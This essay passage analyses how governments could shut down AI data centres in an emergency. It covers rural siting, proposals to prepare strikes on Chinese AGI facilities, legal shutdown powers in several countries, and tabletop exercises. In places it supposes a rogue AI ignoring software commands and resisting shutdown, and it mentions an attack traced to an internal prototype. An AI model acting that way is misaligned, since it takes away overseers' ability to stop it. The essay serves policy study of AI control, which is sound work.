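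Building data centres in rural areas may also make each one a more valuable target. If companies replaced many city sites with a few enormous rural ones, each strike could do more damage to an AI programme. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* predicts that the largest AI campuses will become strategic, high-value targets.

Easier targeting is part of what the scheme's proponents want, because a threat of sabotage must be believable to stop a race for dominance. Arnold objects that rivals may misread what they see. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in nearly every field), when China was really preparing a national cloud service. A country could also underestimate a rival's progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that had needed much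 less money and infrastructure than leading US models, so counting buildings and chips would have understated how far the company had come.

A frightened government might attack first because it expected its rival to do the same. A mistaken strike would kill fewer people if the site were far from a city, but officials would also have one less reason to check their evidence before ordering it.

Siting computers away from people helps a government dealing with a rogue AI at home less than it seems to, because a power cut already spares the people living nearby. Siting also does not reduce functional dependence, which is the harder problem. A hospital that relies on the computers would still lose their services in a shutdown if they were 200 kilometres away. If all 20 units of harm in the first example came from lost services, *C* would still be 20 after the move, and the limit on *w* would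 still be 1.5.

A remote site may even be harder to shut down. If it has its own gas-fired power station, the local electricity company can't stop the computers by disconnecting them from the grid. Officials would need the operator's cooperation, or would have to close a gas pipeline that might serve other customers. But a site that draws nothing from the grid can't disturb it by switching off suddenly, as the data centers in Virginia did, and cutting the site's power won't black out a neighbouring clinic. A government could keep most of this advantage by requiring each new site to have a manual power switch and a fuel valve that outside engineers can reach and know how to use.

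Any rule on where data centers can be built would work slowly. Axios reports that companies were building or planning nearly 3,000 new data centers in the United States in late 2025. A rule could still influence where the planned ones go, but moving a finished one would mean building it again elsewhere.

### The proposal to prepare strikes on China

A government worried about an AI system in another country can't simply send an engineer to switch it off. *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers what the United States could do if China were about to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI usually means AI that can match people on a wide variety of tasks. The paper mainly concerns a rival government's use of AI, although it also lists loss of control among the ways AGI could affect the balance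 of power.

News coverage in early September focused on bombing. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Jacob Stokes as writing that a country that had fallen behind could sabotage the leading country's systems through infiltration or cyberattacks. Stokes thought cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him describing missiles and bombs as the final option, which "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk".

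The headlines overstate the recommendation. The relevant one of the summary's nine recommendations is to hold a scenario exercise that tests "when and how the United States might intervene" to stop China from developing AGI, and none is to bomb a data center. Stokes also explicitly declines to judge whether AGI will emerge, although Wilkins and TechRadar say he treats it as inevitable. He examines a world in which it is imminent or already exists. Stokes did raise military action himself at an online event, where he said that the Pentagon and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify it.

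William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, replied that strikes on Chinese data centers could start a war between nuclear powers, and that it would be reckless to attack them for what they might do in the future. His second point has some support in the laws of war. Article 52 of Additional Protocol I covers an object's planned use as well as its current use, but the possibility that a computer might one day help an army is a much weaker reason to attack it than a plan to use it that way. Attackers must also weigh harm to civilians against a concrete and direct military advantage, which a guess about future technology can hardly provide.

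*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial response in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, likens talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism. It also warns that any country's chip plants, power grids or supercomputers could become targets once a rival called them a strategic threat. The worry about precedent is reasonable, even though China has an obvious interest in raising it. According to Egypt Independent, Iran and the United States have already attacked at least five data centers in the Gulf region, including one of Iran's.

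TechRadar asks whether China could justify bombing American data centers on the same grounds, and how anyone would verify that a country had AGI. Verification is the harder problem for Stokes's proposal, because a site that trains AI models may look much like a cloud site that stores bank and hospital records. Striking the cloud site by mistake would cut off the people who rely on it.

The benefit might also be temporary. The forum post *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* estimates that destroying a country's AI computers would delay it by roughly one to five years. To gain that delay, the attacker would risk nuclear war and an unknown amount of harm to Chinese civilians. Officials might well decide not to strike if an exercise made them estimate the delay, the risk of nuclear war and the harm to civilians.

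### Who can order a shutdown

The European Union has one of the more direct powers over AI models. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task. Article 101 allows fines for refusing. Under the Act's original timetable, these powers began on 2 August 2026.

However, the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack came from an internal prototype, so a similar model in Europe might fall outside the Commission's powers until its developer released it. In addition, Article 93 is directed at the model's provider and doesn't authorise the Commission to close a data center.

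In the United States, Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take control of facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. Congress had telephones and telegraphs in mind. It is unclear whether a data center counts as such a facility, or whether an AI with no government behind it could amount to a threat of war.

Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, requires new customers that draw 75 megawatts or more to install equipment for cutting off their electricity when the grid is short of power. The same equipment could disconnect a data center running a rogue AI, but the law provides for its use during power shortages, and the site's own generators could keep the computers running.

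Emergency powers elsewhere are broader. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations in a serious emergency, and they could probably use these to close a data center. China's Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities temporarily restrict network communications in a particular region during a major security incident, with approval from the State Council. Such a restriction would be close to the wide shutdown that RAND's players doubted the United States could manage, and it would cut off hospitals along with the AI.

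Legal authority is of limited use unless the companies that own the equipment cooperate. RAND's players expected to need help from operators and manufacturers, some of them foreign. Some players wanted physical shutdown switches, presumably because an AI that controlled a machine might ignore software commands. In two runs, the discussion turned to the risks for security and civil rights. If officials can turn off a machine remotely, a hacker could use the same switch, and so could a government that wanted to silence its critics.

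Rehearsals so far have been discussions. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, held a tabletop exercise with companies on responding to AI security incidents. It focused on working together and sharing information. RAND's exercises included some serving officials but were not government drills, and the exercise CNAS recommends is about stopping China. No government is publicly known to have practised shutting down a working AI site.

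A small test could start with one data center on a quiet night. The operator would gradually power down the AI computers for an hour while hospitals and utilities switched to their substitutes, with extra staff on duty in case something failed. Engineers would record every service that stopped unexpectedly. Some would probably belong to customers who didn't know they depended on the site.
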